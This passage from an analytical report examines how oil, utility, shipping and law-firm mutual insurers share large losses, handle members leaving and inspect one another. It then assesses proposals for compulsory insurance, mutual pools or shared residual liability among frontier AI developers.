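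The new surcharge is stricter but still small compared with the claims that trigger it. Everen collected $496 million in premiums in 2024, when it had about 72 members, so an average member paid roughly $6.9 million. The maximum surcharge for that member would be about $17 million over five years, less than 4 percent of a full $450 million claim. The formula counts claims regardless of cause, so unlucky members pay the surcharge as well as careless ones.

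### The price of leaving

HMRC's manual describes a minimum commitment of five years. By 2013 a member could leave at the end of any year if it gave notice by September 30, but it had to pay its withdrawal premium immediately.

A departing member's bill depends on recent losses. If losses are the same every year, the member still owes five instalments on the latest year, four on the year before, and so on down to one. Each instalment is a fifth of the member's share of a year's losses, so the 15 instalments add up to three years' premiums. The bill can be far larger after a catastrophe.

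OIL tells each member how much that member would owe if it left. Auditors typically make members record this amount in their accounts as a possible liability, even if they have no plans to leave. Bermuda's financial regulator and S&P count some of this amount as supporting OIL's capital, much as NEIL counts its right to bill its members.

The withdrawal premium prevents a company from escaping its share of old losses, but it adds little to the cost of leaving. Elm pays $16 million whether it stays or goes, though it pays most of it sooner if it goes. A company that expects other members to have bad losses therefore still has good reason to leave. Under a harsher rule described by Marsh, a former member can report claims for up to five years, but what it collects after leaving cannot exceed roughly what it would have received if OIL had closed down and divided its assets. A company waiting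 for payment on a big claim would therefore be unwise to leave.

### The cap on a single event

OIL caps its total payout for any one event across all its members. The cap is now $1.35 billion, up from $900 million in 2013. Both figures are three times the limit for one member at the time, so OIL can pay three full claims from one event before it starts to scale payments down.

Marsh warns that members could then recover much less than their policy limits, but gives no formula for the reduction. Suppose OIL reduces all claims in the same proportion, and an earthquake damages refineries owned by five members, each with a valid claim for $450 million. The claims total $2.25 billion, but OIL pays only $1.35 billion, so each member receives 60 percent of its claim, or $270 million, and has to cover the other $180 million itself. If the earthquake had damaged only three of the refineries, each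 owner would have received the full $450 million.

Like NEIL's caps for storms and terrorism, this cap protects the mutual at the expense of the members that have just suffered a disaster. Without it, the whole membership would have to repay $2.25 billion over the next five years.

### The 2005 hurricanes

OIL suffered $2.8 billion in losses in 2005, when hurricanes including Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf of Mexico, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). Members with no property near the Gulf had to help pay. World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* puts OIL's premiums for one year around this time at $1.2 billion, about two and a half times what Everen charged in 2024.

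Oil companies could bear the increase fairly easily because energy prices jumped after the storms. Regulated electric utilities could absorb little or none of it, and few of them gained from the higher prices. World Insurance Report says the events of 2005 hurt utilities more than any other group in the mutual. The utilities were paying for damage to a type of property that most of them presumably did not own.

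The Royal Gazette's *Nine Oil Insurance shareholders leave* reports that nine of OIL's 83 members left on January 1, 2007, compared with two to four in a normal year. George Hutchings, then OIL's chief operating officer, said that the nine came from almost every part of the business and had no common reason for leaving. At least two also owned shares in sEnergy, a sister insurer that was closing down. World Insurance Report counts 12 members that decided not to continue after the renewals of June 2007, nine of them regulated utilities. The 12 may include some or all of the January group, so the total was between 12 and 21.

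This looks like adverse selection, since the companies safest from hurricanes had the most reason to leave. OIL's membership had fallen to 55 by June 2013, although mergers may explain part of the fall. At the end of 2024 it had 72 members, the most since 2005.

Departing members paid an exit charge, but it is not clear how much. Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1* reports that the members leaving in January held about 12 percent of the mutual's weighted assets. If the 2013 formula had applied to them, and if four-fifths of the $2.8 billion was still unpaid when they left, they would have owed about $270 million for 2005 alone. This is only a rough guide because the rules were different in 2006. Miller's *OIL strikes it rich* credits departing members' penalty premiums with helping OIL to a second year of income after 2005. The exit charge therefore seems to have protected OIL's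 finances, although it did not stop members from leaving.

OIL also halved its cap on cover for a single event, from $1 billion to $500 million. It then raised the cap to $750 million, at the start of 2007 for most events and that June for Atlantic storms. S&P kept OIL's rating at A- but changed the outlook to negative. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported that by August 2008 OIL had cut its premium rates by 12.5 percent for the year but was still trying to settle the outstanding hurricane claims, so some members had been waiting almost three years.

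### Windstorm stops being a shared risk

In October 2006, members met to discuss making companies with property in the path of hurricanes pay more of the cost, according to Business Insurance's *OIL may increase limits for some risks* (2006). From June 2007, the premium plan treated Atlantic windstorms as two sectors, one for onshore property and one for offshore.

By 2013 OIL had restricted this cover much further. It paid 60 percent of the first $250 million of damage from a named Atlantic storm, so a member could collect at most $150 million per storm, compared with a limit of $300 million for other kinds of loss. A member could collect no more than $300 million a year for all Atlantic storms combined.

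All members shared the first $300 million of Atlantic storm losses each year. Members with property exposed to those storms paid the rest, through one pool for onshore losses and another for offshore losses. If storms had cost OIL $1.5 billion in a year, a European utility would have helped pay the first $300 million, and companies with property at risk in the Gulf would have paid the other $1.2 billion.

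Similar restrictions would have applied automatically to other regions after heavy windstorm losses. If a windstorm in Australia, for example, had cost OIL $750 million, or storms there had cost it $1 billion over five years, the restrictions would have started in the next policy year. Members therefore knew in advance that they could lose some of their cover once a risk proved expensive.

In April 2021 the shareholders ended what remained of the sharing of storm losses in the premium plan. Bernews' *Oil Insurance Limited Holds 2021 AGM Virtually* (2021) lists a resolution to eliminate the "Named Windstorm Mutualization Percentage", which, judging by its name, was the share of these losses that all members paid. A month earlier Oil Insurance Limited (2021) had changed its definition of these storms. Its product description from that time includes an exclusion from windstorm cover that the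 2016 description did not have. If the exclusion was for named Atlantic storms, as seems likely, members could no longer claim for a Gulf hurricane.

After one very bad year, OIL's members gradually withdrew, over a decade and a half, from sharing losses from the kind of catastrophe that had hit many of them at once. They are still willing to share losses from fires and explosions, which usually strike one company at a time. The safer developers in an AI pool could easily respond to its first correlated loss in the same way, by refusing to pay for that kind of accident again.

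### Profits that depend on the stock market

OIL lost $675.6 million in 2018 and made $1.03 billion in 2019, a swing of about $1.7 billion. Baker (2021), in *Oil Insurance reports $66.9mn underwriting profit*, puts the 2019 gain from insurance at $364 million, so roughly two-thirds of that year's profit must have come from investments. In 2020 OIL made $467 million, including $420 million from investments.

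The same thing has happened since. The Royal Gazette's *Investment results hand Everen a $776.7m loss* describes another bad year, apparently 2022, and the Gazette's *Everen Ltd reports net income of $679.5m in FY 2023* describes the recovery. These swings are large compared with premiums of about half a billion dollars a year. OIL has to hold a lot of money because it pays claims years before its members repay them, and the value of that money rises and falls with the markets. If a catastrophe coincided with a market crash, OIL would have less capital when it needed more.

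In ordinary times, Everen's investments make membership cheap. It paid its members a dividend of $350 million in 2025, about 70 percent of the premiums it had charged in 2024, and has returned more than $3.8 billion over 12 years. Premiums are also low now because recent losses have been low, but Gallagher Specialty expects premiums to rise soon.

### Very little inspection

In 2013, OIL did not require members to accept engineering inspections or visits, which Marsh listed as an administrative advantage of joining. Members had to show a good safety record when they applied. After that, OIL calculated their premiums using only their accounts, their choice of cover and the mutual's past losses. Two refiners with the same assets and cover paid the same premium, even if one maintained its equipment much better.

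The experience modifier has since added a penalty for heavy losses, but it applies only after claims arrive. NEIL's engineers can find a fault before it causes an accident and raise the member's premium within weeks. There is no sign that OIL has anything similar, although Everen may do more today than OIL did in 2013.

One likely reason is the expense of employing engineers who can judge refineries, mines, pipelines and offshore platforms around the world. Marsh says that OIL's expenses were among the lowest in the insurance industry. Members can also rely on other insurers to assess their sites. Many need commercial policies for lost income and other gaps in OIL's cover, and commercial insurers do consider engineering. Gallagher Specialty reports that in 2025 they cut prices by up to 20 percent for refineries and similar plants that were well engineered, had no recent losses and faced little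 risk from natural disasters. Government safety inspectors also visit many of the same sites.

The companies also have other reasons to prevent accidents. They bear at least the first $10 million of most losses, OIL doesn't pay for lost production, and a bad explosion can kill their staff. OIL may therefore do little harm to safety. But its members have shared each other's losses for more than fifty years without building anything like INPO through the mutual. Marsh mentions only that OIL gives them a forum to exchange information about the industry.

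Each member probably gains too little from checking the others to make it worthwhile. A company with a 2 percent share would save $6 million, spread over five years, if it prevented a $300 million claim at another member's refinery. To do that, it would have to identify the right refinery among hundreds of sites and persuade the owner to fix it. In 2025 an accident at a Hungarian refinery owned by MOL, an Everen member, cost an estimated $450 million. The other members will be repaying Everen until about 2030 for whatever part of that loss it covered.

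## Liability mutuals of utilities, shipowners and law firms

NEIL and Everen mostly sell first-party cover, but several industries have built mutuals for the third-party cover that AI developers mainly lack. American utilities buy it from AEGIS, most of the world's shipowners from 12 clubs, and about half of the 200 most profitable American law firms insure against malpractice claims through their own mutuals.

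### AEGIS and the utilities

Thirteen gas companies founded Associated Electric & Gas Insurance Services (AEGIS) in 1975 after trouble with commercial insurers over prices, terms and the amount of cover available, according to AEGIS. Electric companies joined from 1978, and AEGIS's *2025 Annual Review* reports 364 members. A member can buy up to $50 million of excess liability cover, which pays once a claim passes the member's retention, and up to $75 million for wildfires. The wildfire limit is a quarter of OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover.

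Unlike NEIL, AEGIS has no general right to bill members after a bad year. AEGIS's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 describe it as a "non-assessable" mutual, whose members owe only their unpaid premiums and anything due under its retrospective premium plans. It therefore has to hold enough money in advance, and its surplus was $3.47 billion at the end of 2025. It also earns much of its income from outsiders, through an underwriting business at Lloyd's of London that brought in $1.3 billion of the group's $3 billion in premiums that year. That business and the group's investments produced most of its net income of $479 million. Insuring members made $95 million, and AEGIS gave back $90 million through premium credits.

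Reinsurers carry much of the liability risk. AEGIS had set aside $3.4 billion for excess liability claims at the end of 2025 and expected reinsurers to pay 47 percent of it. Across all of AEGIS's business, reinsurers were more than 90 days late with about $98 million, and one company owed two-thirds of that.

AEGIS also employs loss-control specialists who assess members' risks and advise them on preventing wildfires. In 2025 it introduced credits that help members pay for cyber and property loss control. Sixty-six people from 42 member companies sit on its board and advisory groups, including a loss-control task force, which gives utilities a regular place to compare safety practices. AEGIS calls its advice industry-leading, but it's hard to tell from its profits how many accidents the advice has prevented.

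### What wildfires did to AEGIS's cover

Most natural disasters can only damage a utility's network, but a utility's own equipment can start a wildfire, and the utility may then have to compensate a whole town. *Considerations for a Pooled Insurance Backstop for Utility Wildfire Liability* (Powell, Kincaid and Boff, 2026), a memo for Oregon's energy department, points out that utilities therefore have to plan both for wildfires that damage their network and for those their equipment starts.

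AEGIS had been raising members' limits from $35 million to $50 million since 2018. After other insurers cut their wildfire limits at the start of 2024, AEGIS added $25 million for wildfires alone in June. It then proposed another $100 million through a group that AEGIS's *2025 Wildfire Coverage* (2025) described as "essentially a Mutual within the Mutual".

Members of the group would have signed up for three years. Each would have paid between $0.8 million and $20 million a year, depending on its exposure, and could have claimed up to $100 million in any year and $200 million in total. The group would have paid no more than $750 million in claims over the three years, so four members claiming the maximum would have reached the limit. If claims had been low, AEGIS would have returned 90 percent of the profits to the members whose own accounts were profitable.

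AEGIS planned to exclude California's four major utilities and any member with more than one loss in five years. PG&E is presumably one of the four, and its chief executive sits on AEGIS's board. The exclusion would have made the group safer and cheaper for the other members, but it would have denied the extra cover to the companies whose victims were most likely to need it. The plan depended on enough members joining. It may not have gone ahead, because AEGIS's review of 2025 still lists the wildfire limit as $75 million.

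The effect of wildfires on AEGIS's results is harder to see. In 2025 it added $100.5 million to its estimate of what excess liability claims from earlier years would cost, after adding $91.9 million in 2024 and $66.3 million in 2023. AEGIS attributed each increase to "environmental exposures". Old pollution is a more likely cause than wildfire, because AEGIS's estimates for 2016 to 2024 rose by only about $8 million overall in 2025. The other $92 million or so must relate to years before 2016.

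### Everen Specialty leaves the business

Everen's affiliate Everen Specialty, formerly Oil Casualty Insurance, sold excess liability cover to energy companies for decades. In May 2026 it agreed to pass this business to Mereo Insurance, another Bermuda company (Araullo, 2026, *Mereo expands energy footprint with Everen renewal rights deal*). Mereo began issuing the new and renewed policies on June 1. Everen Specialty's underwriters moved to Mereo, but Everen Specialty continued to handle claims. The deal covers renewals, so Everen Specialty presumably still has to pay claims under its old policies.

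Neither company gave a reason for the exit. Robert Foskey, the Everen group's chief executive, mentioned only continuity for customers that need large limits and a good home for the underwriting team. Heavy losses, a shortage of capital or a wish to concentrate on property insurance would all fit the announcement, so the exit is weak evidence that mutual liability cover doesn't work. Mereo, whose shareholders include a private equity investor (Mereo Insurance, 2026), presumably expects to make money from the same customers.

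But the exit shows that an insurer with close ties to an industry can still stop selling it liability cover. The customers were fortunate that another company was willing to take them on. If an AI pool stopped selling third-party cover because commercial insurers had been right to avoid such cover, there might be no buyer for the business.

### How shipowners share a large claim

Shipowners' liability mutuals, called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, have lasted much longer. They pay for harm such as damaged cargo, pollution and collisions with port equipment. London P&I's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes a 160-year-old club in the International Group, whose 12 clubs insure most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. For the policy year that began in February 2026, the clubs share any claim above $10 million, even though their members compete for cargo.

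| Slice of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All 12 clubs, through their pool |
| $100 million to $750 million | Reinsurers, after the pool has paid the first $104 million due under the main reinsurance contract |
| $750 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" policy |

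Suppose a tanker causes $400 million of damage, and it is the year's first claim above $100 million. The owner's club pays $10 million and the pool pays the next $90 million. The main reinsurance contract covers 72.5 percent of the remaining $300 million, or $217.5 million, but the pool pays the first $104 million of that. The 12 clubs therefore pay $204 million together, and reinsurers pay $196 million. Each club's share of the pool depends on the amount and type of business it insures. The clubs also reinsure part of their pool payments through Hydra, the group's captive.

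The $10 million retention gives a club good reason to turn away careless shipowners, because the club pays for most of their accidents alone. London P&I had only one claim large enough for the pool in 2025/26, when a container ship hit some cranes. But it had to contribute $14.3 million to the other clubs' large claims, about 16 percent of its total P&I claims cost. It inspects its own members' ships more than 250 times a year, but has to rely on the other clubs' judgement about theirs.

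The group's $3.35 billion limit is about 45 times AEGIS's limit for wildfires, but most of the money comes from reinsurers rather than the clubs' pooled funds. On a claim of $3.35 billion, the clubs would pay at most $204 million, or 6 percent. Reinsurers have long experience of shipping accidents and can expect most of them to happen independently of one another. An AI pool would need to persuade reinsurers to cover a risk that most of them currently avoid.

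### Supplementary calls and the charge for leaving

A club whose premiums for a year prove too low can charge its members an assessment, known as a supplementary call. London P&I prefers to avoid these calls. In the year to February 2026 its claims and expenses were 108.4 percent of its premiums, but it earned $33.8 million from investments and finished with a surplus of $21.2 million. As at NEIL, the right to bill members still adds to the club's financial strength. In April 2026 the British insurance regulator allowed it to count $61.6 million in potential calls as capital, nearly a third of its $192.4 million in free reserves.

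A shipowner that leaves a club can usually pay a release call, which frees it from supplementary calls for years that are still open. The release call serves the same purpose as Oil Insurance Limited's withdrawal premium but is harder to set, because the club must predict how much its unsettled claims will grow. During 2025/26, two of London P&I's older claims developed in ways it had neither expected nor reserved for, although this did not affect its operating result. The remaining members pay the difference if the release call is too low, and the departing owner pays for losses that never happened if it is too high.

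### Law firms that inspect their rivals

Law firms compete for clients and have a duty to keep those clients' secrets, so they have more in common with AI developers than reactor owners do. For *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms*, Baker and Swedloff (2017) interviewed 53 people at the firms, their mutuals and commercial insurers. They found that the mutuals' members tell each other about their finances, management, growth plans and malpractice claims.

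The largest law firm mutual is the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), which about 30 firms founded in 1979 after a shortage of liability insurance. By January 2017 it had 213 member firms with 60,507 lawyers. New York and Californian firms set up three smaller mutuals, mostly because ALAS had excluded New York firms and discouraged Californian ones. One of these mutuals, MPC, had nine firms with more than 7,000 lawyers.

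ALAS checks a law firm's management, claims record and approach to preventing losses before admitting it. Each member then appoints a partner to bring ALAS's advice to the firm. Lawyers can also phone ALAS's specialists, who are former partners of member firms, with difficult questions, such as whether taking on a new client would create a conflict of interest.

MPC goes further and audits every member each year. One interviewee from outside the group had heard that its auditors walk down a firm's corridors, pick a lawyer and ask whether that person has read the manual. A commercial insurance executive recalled that MPC had excellent results, which its members credited to peer review. Members could ask each other questions that no firm would answer for an outside insurer, which the executive thought was possible "if there's ten of you and you're all going to the Olympic Club together".

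Another interviewee said that partners hated sitting in a meeting with their firm's claims "up on the board". Some took the information back to their firms and told colleagues that they didn't want to be the bad example next time. These meetings are much like INPO's private meeting for chief executives, except that the partners are direct competitors.

It's less clear how the firms protect their clients. Describing a malpractice claim usually means describing some of the client's affairs. ALAS can limit what rivals see because its permanent staff help manage claims, although partners from member firms also sit on its claims committee. In one of the smaller mutuals, a member facing a claim would call a colleague at another firm for help, sometimes someone it had worked with for 25 years. Audits raise fewer problems, because an auditor can test whether a firm checks for conflicts of interest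 without reading much about any particular case. AI developers may find it harder to limit what an audit reveals, since a detailed account of how a company tests its model could show what the model can do.

### Why the safest firms stay

ALAS charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same retention and limit, whatever its claims record. A commercial insurer estimated in 2014 that a firm with a clean record for ten years could pay 30 to 35 percent less elsewhere. ALAS reports that 98 to 100 percent of its firms have renewed each year for 22 years, even though adverse selection should have driven its safest members away.

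The law firms gave Baker and Swedloff several reasons for insuring through a mutual. They feared that a commercial insurer would drop them in the next insurance shortage, and they trusted the mutual to pay without looking for excuses. Prestige helped too, and one general counsel from a firm outside the mutual ALAS joked that it was "for the studly firms". Members also do similar work, so nobody can single out one kind of firm as the obvious source of the losses, the way the utilities in Oil Insurance Limited could after the 2005 hurricanes.

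In the liability crisis of the mid-1980s, about 15 other firms created an insurer called PLUG to fill a gap in their cover. PLUG stopped issuing policies after the 1991 policy year, once commercial insurers offered acceptable terms again. Unlike the other mutuals, it did no inspections or loss-prevention work. AI developers that pooled their losses only because insurers had turned them away might well build something similar and leave it as soon as they could.

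### Does peer review prevent malpractice?

Baker and Swedloff's interviews are good evidence that competing firms will accept inspection by an insurer they own. Several lawyers distinguished between advice from fellow lawyers and orders from an outside company. But the study doesn't measure whether members make fewer mistakes. Baker and Swedloff found many of their interviewees through earlier ones, so the sample was not random, and members who had spent years on a mutual's committees had good reason to think well of it.

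A low claims rate would not settle the question either, since the mutuals may have good results mainly because careful firms join them. ALAS selects firms that already take loss prevention seriously, and firms that dislike meetings and audits tend to stay away. One general counsel said joining would have taken more time and energy than many partners wanted to give.

Comparing members with other firms has become harder because commercial insurers have copied the mutuals. The broker Aon set up its own loss-prevention unit to compete with ALAS and also serves two of the smaller mutuals. Commercial insurers argue that the gap between them and the mutuals is smaller than members believe. Baker and Swedloff take this argument seriously, though they still think the mutuals are more committed to preventing losses. If competition from the mutuals led commercial insurers to improve, it may have made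 non-members safer too, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would not show that benefit.

Familiarity with a competitor also has limits. A partner in one small mutual wondered how a European reinsurer could have judged Dewey, a New York firm that collapsed, and was confident that the mutual's members could judge each other better. But Dewey had belonged to the New York firms' own mutual. Membership evidently did not save the firm, though its collapse doesn't prove that the peer review of malpractice risks had failed.

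### Why liability is harder to pool than property

AEGIS sells both property and liability cover, and it pays property claims faster. On average it pays 52 percent of the cost of its American property claims within two years, compared with 19 percent for excess liability claims. At the end of 2025 it still expected to pay $453 million, after reinsurance, for liability claims from before 2016, and $1,000 for property claims of the same age.

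Cost estimates for recent years can also change substantially. AEGIS first estimated that its 2022 excess liability claims would cost $343 million. It raised the estimate to $433 million in 2024, then cut it to $406 million in 2025. A mutual that has already returned its surplus or released a departing member may discover that it charged too little.

Suppose a company, Hazel, has a 2 percent share of a liability mutual and leaves when the unsettled claims seem likely to cost $400 million. It pays $8 million when it leaves. If the claims eventually cost $1 billion, Hazel's share should have been $20 million, and the remaining members have to cover the other $12 million. The mutual could keep the right to bill Hazel later, as NEIL does for six years after each policy year. But AEGIS has paid only about 81 percent of its excess liability costs after six years, so a liability mutual with NEIL's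 deadline could lose the right to bill former members while important claims were still open.

Insurers can limit the delay by writing policies that cover claims made during the year, whenever the mistake happened. AEGIS writes most of its excess liability cover this way, and American lawyers' policies have generally worked like this since the late 1970s. The insurer then knows sooner which claims it faces, although settling them may still take years.

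In return, the policyholder risks being left without cover for a claim when it changes insurers. The old insurer may argue that the claim arrived too late, and the new one may argue that the firm knew about the problem before it bought the policy. One general counsel told Baker and Swedloff about the "horror story" of Pepper Hamilton, a Philadelphia law firm that got into a dispute over whether it should have reported a claim in an earlier year. The mutuals reassure their members by keeping the same terms for a long time and promising not to exploit such technicalities. An AI developer could face the same problem if it released a model in 2026, left the pool in 2028 and was first sued over the model in 2030.

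Changes in the law are more difficult for a mutual to manage, because they can cause losses for many members at once. A court that widens one company's liability may widen its competitors' too, including for things they did years earlier. During the crisis of the mid-1980s, premiums across most kinds of American liability insurance more than doubled in two years, even though insurers were selling less cover. The law-firm mutuals kept insuring their members, but Baker and Swedloff's impression is that these mutuals don't try to protect firms from a profession-wide rise in risk, except by spreading the higher premiums over several years. If a court held AI developers responsible for what users do with their models, a pool could give its members time to pay, but they would still have to pay the whole increase unless reinsurers had agreed to share it.

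## The proposals for a mutual or shared liability among AI developers

Shipowners and law firms formed their liability mutuals by choice, but the two most detailed proposals for AI assume that developers won't do the same without a legal incentive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would require developers to buy catastrophe insurance that they could probably get only from a pool. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would require each developer to pay when a competitor causes a catastrophe and runs out of money.

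### A compulsory policy that only a pool could supply

Trout gives several reasons why a developer might take too little care. Once it has caused more damage than it can pay for, further damage costs it nothing, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. It also competes for customers with rivals that can copy much of the safety research it pays for, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer with its own money at risk might correct some of this, but insurance also creates moral hazard, so it makes AI safer only if the insurer prevents more harm than the moral hazard causes. Trout thinks this depends heavily on the details of the legal requirement.

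| | The law Trout expects to achieve little | The law Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failure, systemic failures of AI agents, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
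| Captives | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | For example, an AM Best rating of A or better |

Under the weaker law, Trout expects commercial insurers to cut prices to win customers and learn what to charge only as claims come in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which would do little to restrain their owners.

The stronger law requires far more cover than insurers want to sell. After talking to people in the industry, Trout estimated that a few insurers might cover a developer's catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and the South Texas reactors paid NEIL about 0.3 percent. At 6 to 10 percent, an insurer could pay out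 the full limit every 10 to 17 years and still break even before expenses. Trout expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million. These are rough figures from private conversations, but they fit OpenAI's reported trouble in getting even $300 million.

A developer that needed $2 billion would therefore have to find a new kind of insurer. Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If developers can't agree on one, the threat is a joint underwriting association, a pool through which regulators can make insurers share a risk they don't want. Trout expects this pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses. Either body would probably be the only seller. Because it would hold only a few huge policies, it would have to study the technology before any claims came in. Developers could lend engineers to a mutual,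 as reactor owners do to INPO.

The plan could run into trouble in its first year. A new mutual with a handful of members, no claims record and losses that could hit all of them at once might not earn an A rating from AM Best, which NEIL holds after more than forty years. Insurers joined ANI's predecessors by invitation, and several have since left, which weakens Trout's comparison of the compulsory pool with ANI's beginnings. If neither the mutual nor the pool were ready when the law took effect, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to waive the insurance requirement. Trout calls halting AI for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory, and developers could reasonably guess that a government would agree and grant the waiver.

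The required limit is also only about 1.5 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before its share sale. A policy of that size would add little to what such a company could pay its victims. Its main value would be to create an insurer dedicated to understanding AI catastrophes.

### A mutual that investigates incidents

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, peer-review incidents and pool safety research. It argues that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to govern AI on their own. Most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, so no expert works out what went wrong or what the company could have done differently.

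All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million. AIUC has its own safety standard, AIUC-1, so it stands to gain if insurance and private standards become normal in the industry. Trout (2026) disclosed the connection in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* and added that AIUC did not fund the underlying research, which predated the job there.

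The nuclear industry splits this work between NEIL and INPO. The AI mutual would do all of it, as the law firms' mutuals do on a smaller scale. One advantage of combining the roles is that an insurer about to pay a large claim can insist on an investigation. But a member might be reluctant to write down its mistakes if a victim's lawyer could later demand to see the record.

Much of the benefit of a developer's safety research goes to its competitors, so each developer spends too little on it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that a mutual could overcome this by pooling research, because all its members gain from fewer losses. The report's 37 authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE, although being listed did not commit them or their employers to everything in it.

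The same report places the mutual between commercial insurers, which would pay first, and the government. It estimates that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. The government would pay for losses above that. In return, it could demand better security, more transparency and a share of the premiums. It could also give the insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private inspector could produce.

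Trout and colleagues take this structure from the Price-Anderson Act and describe the government as its third layer. But for large reactors, that layer is now only a promise that Congress will consider paying. The Act is a good precedent for making an industry pay for the second layer, but a poor one for guaranteeing that the government will pay for the third.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist of AIUC begin with the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. Brick houses change little once built, but Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so an AI mutual would have to keep inspecting its members as their models changed.

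### Owing what a competitor cannot pay

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would owe the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. The proposal borrows from state guaranty funds, which make solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. It doesn't require anyone to buy insurance.

In an invented example, Maple causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $60 billion before going bankrupt. Its three competitors, Oak, Pine and Rowan, have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2. They owe the remaining $40 billion in those proportions, so Oak pays $20 billion, Pine $12 billion and Rowan $8 billion.

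Maple gets no help until it has nothing left. This controls moral hazard much better than the Price-Anderson assessments, under which the company responsible for an accident pays no more per reactor than its competitors. Maple has as much reason to be careful as it does today, and its competitors have a new reason to worry about how careful it is. Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers that expect a competitor to become reckless have more reason to pressure it.

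The risk scores are a weaker part of the design because they would mostly measure size. Friedman suggests calculating them from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products. If Rowan doubled its spending on safety tests but kept training models of the same size, its score would stay at 2, and it would still owe $8 billion. Everen's premium formula has much the same flaw. A score that reflected how careful developers are would require inspections, and Friedman leaves the developers to decide whether and how to conduct them.

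Bankrupting Maple first could also do harm. Its best researchers and models might end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor, and Maple might have been the developer best placed to prevent the next disaster. Friedman therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, or a decision by an official. Maple could then survive, but it might have to repay its competitors over time and lose access to government grants and some legal protections.

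Under this plan, developers might set up a mutual to protect themselves from each other's debts. It could sell basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and further layers to those that did more, with contributions based on risk. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites the large law firms' mutuals as evidence that fierce competitors can form one. They are a useful precedent for cooperation but not for pricing, because ALAS, one of these mutuals, doesn't charge riskier firms more. Friedman also suggests an explicit antitrust exemption, so that developers could agree on safety practices and audits without fear of prosecution.

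The proposal depends on courts finding the first developer liable. Friedman admits that if courts rarely did so, the other developers would have little to fear. The proposal also sets no obvious limit on what those developers might owe. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than the whole industry could pay.

### Other ways to divide the losses

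*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability cover from private insurers. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme ones. This is nearly the reverse of Trout's plan, in which the pool covers catastrophes. Stetler's pool would be easier to keep solvent, but its members would have less at stake in each other's worst accidents and so less reason to prevent them.

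Another design copies the shipowners' clubs. AI vendors and the businesses that use their products would form a separate mutual in each sector, such as finance, healthcare or recruitment, and pay into a fund to compensate people harmed by autonomous systems. A club with hundreds of members could spread ordinary losses more widely than a few developers could. But if most members used the same few models, a single fault could cause losses for many of them at once. Members such as hospitals would also know little about how to inspect the models they bought.

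Investors could also supply money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The money is in a trust from the start, so nobody has to collect it from struggling developers after a disaster. The bonds are an expensive source of money, though, and Trout and colleagues estimate that they provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. They also doubt that outside investors could judge the risk without the inspections and standards that an insurer needs.

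### Can insurers act as regulators?

Serious critics doubt that an insurer will make AI safer. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in a 2022 article that insurers often do little to reduce harm. According to Trout, one of their main reasons is that an insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the teaching.

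A monopoly avoids this problem, which is one reason Trout wants a single mutual or pool. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to support the view that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, so the disagreement over a mutual is narrower than the articles' titles suggest.

But Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer creates another danger. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts tend to judge carelessness against what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could keep claims down by keeping that standard low. It might even oppose a member that wanted to raise the standard, because the other members would then look careless.

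Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout had already proposed applying this rule from nuclear law to defined AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, as reactor operators effectively are, and the law would cap what it owed. Trout argued that a cap need not make developers careless if it was well above what they could pay. For a company as rich as Anthropic, that cap would have to be many times higher than the Price-Anderson cap.

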